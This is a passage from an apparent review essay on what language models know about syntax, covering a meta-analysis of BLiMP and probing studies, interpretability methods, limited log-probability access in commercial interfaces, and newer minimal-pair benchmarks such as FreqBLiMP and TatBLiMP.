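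The 337 papers that remained include HANS, Ettinger's tests, BLiMP, the structural probe, Holmes and the study by Agarwal and colleagues. The review therefore summarises much of the evidence described so far and does not independently confirm it.

The team recorded 3,074 results and coded each study on 32 variables, such as the models and languages it tested. For four of the variables, they used AI tools to extract information but decided the final labels themselves. No second person repeated the coding, because the team regarded it as copying facts stated in the papers. That is reasonable for the name of a model, but less so for whether a study found clear or mixed evidence of syntactic knowledge.

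Few of the individual studies could have given an overall picture. Sixty-two percent of the papers covered only one area of syntax. Only 42 studies used a benchmark, and 29 of those used BLiMP.

### What models find easy and hard

BLiMP allows the cleanest comparison because every model judges the same English pairs. Eleven papers reported separate scores for its categories, giving 368 scores. Graichen and colleagues also collected more than 1,500 accuracy scores from 76 other studies, covering 113 languages. These studies used very different tests, so the team fitted a regression to separate the influences on accuracy:

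accuracy = b₀ + phenomenon + model type + 0.065 × language support + study + model + error

The study and model terms account for differences in test difficulty between studies and in overall ability between models. Language support measures, on a five-level scale, how much digital text and how many language tools exist for a language.

| Phenomenon | Median score on BLiMP | Accuracy in other studies, compared with the average phenomenon |
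|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Above 85% | 11 points higher |
| Parts of speech and other properties of words | Not a BLiMP category | 12 points higher |
| Binding ("Lori helped him / himself") | Below 75% | No clear difference |
| Argument structure | Below 75% | 9 points lower |
| Words like "ever" (with negation in the other studies) | Below 75% | 9 points lower |
| Control and raising ("There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping") | Below 75% | Not estimated separately |
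| Quantifiers | Below 75% | Not estimated separately |
| Islands | Below 75% | Not estimated separately |
| Hierarchical structure, such as clauses inside clauses | Not a BLiMP category | 6 points lower |

The best model reached or exceeded the human score in 7 of 11 categories. (BLiMP has 12 categories, and 368 scores at the reported average of 31 per category also point to 12, so the 11 may be a slip.)

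Graichen and colleagues conclude that models are better at formal syntax than at the syntax–semantics interface, where grammatical form and meaning interact. The claim about formal syntax is well supported, since models did well on agreement in both sets of results. The claim about the interface depends on how one classifies the phenomena. The review puts islands at the interface, but many linguists treat them as syntax. Ellipsis also involves meaning, yet several models matched or beat people on it, perhaps because BLiMP tests only one kind of ellipsis, with errors that are easy to detect. Binding was difficult for models on BLiMP but not in the other studies. People's scores also vary between categories, so some of the differences in models' scores come from the test sentences.

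We also can't learn much about good models from the medians. The average BLiMP score in the database is 72%, while GPT-2 scored 81.5% in the original study in 2019, so many of the models must have been weaker than GPT-2. RoBERTa large, also from 2019, did best among the models with a score for every category.

The language tested made a larger difference than any syntactic phenomenon. Each additional level of support for a language added about 6.5 points, or 26 points from the lowest level to the highest. This estimate depends heavily on MultiBLiMP, which supplied 77% of the agreement scores, but the gap persists in newer models. In the 2026 tests by Chen and Jumelet, the largest base models from six families averaged 98% on the seven languages with the most web text and 65% on the 36 with the least.

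### One score ranks models, but a profile shows what is hard

To see how much a model's ranking depends on the phenomenon tested, Graichen and colleagues ranked the models on each BLiMP category and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. The average was 0.58, so two categories typically put about 79% of pairs of models in the same order. The ranking for argument structure agreed most with the one for control and raising (0.82, or 91% of pairs). Quantifiers were the exception, and their ranking agreed only weakly or moderately with the rest.

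A single score therefore carries much of the ranking. These invented scores show what it leaves out:

| | Agreement | Argument structure | Quantifiers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 82% | 74% | 84% |
| Model B | 90% | 75% | 66% | 77% |
| Model C | 81% | 67% | 59% | 69% |

All the columns rank the models in the same order, so the average is enough to pick the best one. But a researcher who wants to know what models fail to learn from text needs the separate columns, because the average doesn't show that all three models do worst on quantifiers. Li's division of labour between leaderboards and probing would fit these results less well if each phenomenon had ranked the models differently.

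Graichen and colleagues suggest that the consistent rankings reflect a general syntactic ability. As with Holmes, differences in model size and training text could produce the same pattern. The models also ranged from very weak to very good, so the rankings would probably agree less among models of similar strength, which are the ones people usually choose between.

Specific weaknesses can still differ from one model to another. GPT-2 handled attractors far worse than Transformer-XL did, a difference that a score for the whole category would hide. The phenomena usually improve together, but Renduchintala and Bhatia improved results on individual BLiMP sets by adding a small amount of text.

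### Why the probing studies look so similar

Of 147 studies that probed hidden states, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and this share hardly varied between phenomena, unlike the BLiMP results. Graichen and colleagues see this contrast as further support for Agarwal and colleagues' warning that a successful probe doesn't show how well a model uses the information the probe finds.

The coding of the studies could produce this contrast by itself. It recorded only whether each study succeeded, failed or found mixed results, so a probe with 70% accuracy and one with 95% could both count as successes. If BLiMP had been coded the same way, by whether a model did better than guessing, 360 of the 368 scores would have been successes and most of the differences between categories would have disappeared.

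Studies that report a probe's accuracy on each phenomenon find that it varies. The grammaticality probe of Wang and colleagues, for example, did much better on words like "ever" than on ellipsis. Li and Kim found that their probes could detect ungrammatical sentences in general but missed certain types of grammatical error in all the models tested. They don't know whether the hidden states lack this information or their simple probe couldn't extract it.

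Publication bias probably also inflates the 85%, because researchers are more likely to publish probes that work. Graichen and colleagues acknowledge this. The figure is good evidence that hidden states contain syntactic information, but not that they do so equally for every phenomenon.

### Whose weaknesses these are

BERT accounts for 30% of the results in the database, or 58% with its variants. The survey behind Holmes found a similar concentration. In 69% of the papers, researchers tested only English, and in 91% they included English. Bowman's warning against reporting old failures as current ones therefore applies to the whole profile. The profile can suggest where a new model might be weak, but a claim about that model needs a new test.

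The choice of models also makes it hard to compare encoders with decoders, since only 13% of the studies included both. On BLiMP, decoders scored about 9 points lower after a correction for the amount of training text, but the other studies showed no clear difference. The correction is doubtful because it adds a fixed 0.002 points for every billion tokens, so a trillion more tokens would add only 2 points. The review reports that scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of text, which means that early tokens help far more than later ones. Above one billion parameters, the papers tested only decoders on BLiMP, so the two designs can't be compared there at that size.

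The methods limit what the profile can explain. In 81% of cases researchers only observed a model, and in 19% they changed something inside it to see the effect. Graichen and colleagues wanted to combine the findings about internal mechanisms, but splitting the studies by method and phenomenon left too few in each group, so they report only that 79% of 140 such studies found clear evidence of syntactic knowledge.

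*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from July, covers these mechanisms in more detail, without counting results. It argues for an "intermediate view", in which models reuse some internal mechanisms across grammatical tasks, but those mechanisms depend on how common the words are and are only partly understood. Using subject-verb agreement as its example, it describes how evidence can build up:

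1. Compare the probabilities of "The keys are" and "The keys is". A model might pass because it has memorised a common phrase.
2. Apply the model's final prediction step to the hidden states of earlier layers. This shows at which layer the correct verb form becomes more likely.
3. Use activation patching to bring in hidden states from a sentence with the correct subject, and measure the effect: P(correct verb, with the new state) − P(correct verb, without it). A large effect is evidence that the model uses that state.
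4. Look for individual features that represent number. One tool is a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a hidden state as **x** ≈ **b** + Σ fᵢ(**x**)**d**ᵢ. Each **d**ᵢ is a direction that may have a recognisable meaning, such as "plural subject", and training keeps most of the fᵢ at zero.
5. Trace how these features affect one another, and check that the same pathway works with attractors and with different nouns.

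According to the survey, a strong claim about a mechanism requires three things: a causal effect, success beyond one template, and evidence against simpler explanations based on word frequency. Most studies in the database can't meet the first requirement because they involve no intervention. Even interventions can mislead, since they may activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The survey also notes that tracing pathways gets harder as models grow, and that most of this research, too, is on English.

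### What commercial models let outsiders measure

Outside researchers can't take most of these steps with the leading commercial models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that no frontier company's interface gives access to hidden states or attention. This rules out probing classifiers, structural probes and every intervention on a model's internal states.

Access to probabilities is shrinking as well. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared what the interfaces returned:

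| Model | Release | Log-probabilities | Most alternatives per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | December 2025 and March 2026 | Depends on the settings | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | November 2025 and February 2026 | No | – |
| All Claude models | – | No | – |

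The details can change without a new release. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-5.4 had started accepting requests for 20 alternatives, while the same request failed on its smaller version. Google's restriction also applies to models newer than those in the table. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's forum, J_Kvt found that Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities either.

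A further obstacle is that OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, seem to give outsiders no probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* reports that OpenAI withdrew log-probabilities from models while they are reasoning, that is, writing out intermediate steps before the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning settings only from "low" to "max", and its *model guidance* rules out "none" for GPT-6.1 Sol. A test of either model therefore measures a judgement made after some deliberation, whereas Chen and Jumelet switched reasoning off to measure immediate judgements.

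Testing a minimal pair requires the probabilities of two sentences that the tester has written, and even an interface that returns log-probabilities may not provide these. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) found that some commercial interfaces give probabilities only for words the model has generated. A tester could instead ask for the next word after "The car behind those trees" and look for "is" and "are" among the alternatives. This works for common verbs, but "disgust" and "disgusts" are unlikely to be among the five most probable words after "These casseroles".

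*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions another option, estimating probabilities by having the model answer many times. In 100 samples, a word with probability 0.20 would appear about 20 times and one with probability 0.05 about 5 times, which is enough to tell them apart. But if the probabilities were 1/1,000 and 1/8,000, even 8,000 samples would contain the first word only about 8 times and the second about once. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs, so sampling is impractical for most of them.

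The remaining option is to prompt the model to choose the correct sentence. A wrong answer doesn't establish that the model lacks the rule, as Llama 3.1's results showed.

### Tests of newer models

Basic grammar tests no longer distinguish commercial models. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) tested how well six of them could correct 15 sentences containing 39 grammatical errors. GPT-5 found all 39, and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and even GPT-4o, from 2024, each found 38. The few misses were defensible alternatives. Problems with specialist vocabulary separated the models much better, with Claude Opus 4.6 catching 15 of 19 and GPT-4o only 2.

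BLiMP is close to the same point. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, gave GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 348 BLiMP pairs, about five from each set. About 20 people had already judged each pair. None of the three models is its company's strongest. At least two of the three chose the sentence that BLiMP marks as acceptable in 98.3% of the pairs, while most of the people chose it in 94.5%.

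The models evidently follow BLiMP's labels more closely than people do, so their higher score doesn't mean that they know English better. In 19 pairs, no more than half of the people preferred the sentence that BLiMP labels acceptable, such as "James is pleasant to flee from" over "James is apt to flee from". When choosing between the sentences, the models picked the one labeled unacceptable in only 9% to 20% of such pairs, while a single person did so in 47%. The models may have learned textbook grammar or seen BLiMP itself, which has been public since 2019.

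Tang and Qu also found that the commercial models tend to go wrong on the same pairs as much smaller ones. They scored ten open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on the English pairs and on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. They considered only pairs in which most people supported the intended sentence, and compared the open models' accuracy on those that Gemini had rejected and those it had accepted:

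Δ = accuracy on rejected pairs − accuracy on accepted pairs

Δ averaged −18.9 points and was negative for every open model. A smaller study in Dutch, with the method fixed in advance, gave −13.4. Some of this overlap is ordinary difficulty, because pairs that a single person rejected were also 13.7 points harder for the open models. The French results also concern more than syntax, since one rejected pair differs only in whether the sentence uses "copinages" or the English loanword "plugs". Still, the result suggests that researchers can use open models to learn at least which sentences are likely to cause a closed model trouble.

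Some of the original weaknesses remain in recent models when researchers control the vocabulary. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests the same constructions with common and rare words. These are the average scores for some of them, with probabilities from seven models and yes-or-no answers from six:

| Construction | By probability, common words | By probability, rarest words | When asked, common words | When asked, rarest words |
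|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns agree in gender | 97% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Passives (one of two sets) | 80% | 66% | 91% | 76% |
| Islands ("Whose hat should Tonya wear?" / "Whose should Tonya wear hat?") | 77% | 69% | 79% | 72% |
| Binding (one set) | 66% | 56% | 91% | 73% |
| "Brett knew what / that many waiters find" | 25% | 23% | 52% | 45% |

Agreement is again easiest, and the last construction is difficult with either method, whether the words are common or rare. A score of 25% means that the models usually preferred the wrong sentence. This may be because "knew that" is a more common phrase than "knew what", and the error shows only when the sentence ends without an object for "find".

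Models may have learned the grammatical rule despite their lower scores with rare words. Judging a passive, for instance, also depends on whether the verb can take an object, which a model may never have learned for a rare verb. *FreqBLiMP* cautions against treating the drop purely as a loss of grammatical knowledge. The results still agree with the July survey's view that models' grammatical abilities depend partly on word frequency.

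Newer models can also do more demanding linguistic work. In *How Useful are LLMs for Grammar Engineering?* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote formal grammar rules for single constructions in Cantonese and English, and 84% to 92% of the rules were correct, depending on the language and the input. This task measures skill at describing a language, which is useful to linguists but is only weak evidence that a model follows the same rules when it writes.

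Outside the major languages, the strongest general models may not be the best available. *TatBLiMP* (2026) found that models trained from scratch on Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, ranked far above frontier multilingual models on Tatar minimal pairs. A profile based on English would not have predicted this. *TatBLiMP* does not give a full profile of Tatar either, because it took its list of phenomena from English tests, and competent Tatar models get most of the pairs right. It leaves out vowel harmony, which makes the vowels in a suffix match those in the rest of the word. A model could therefore do well on the whole test and still make errors that a Tatar speaker would hear immediately.
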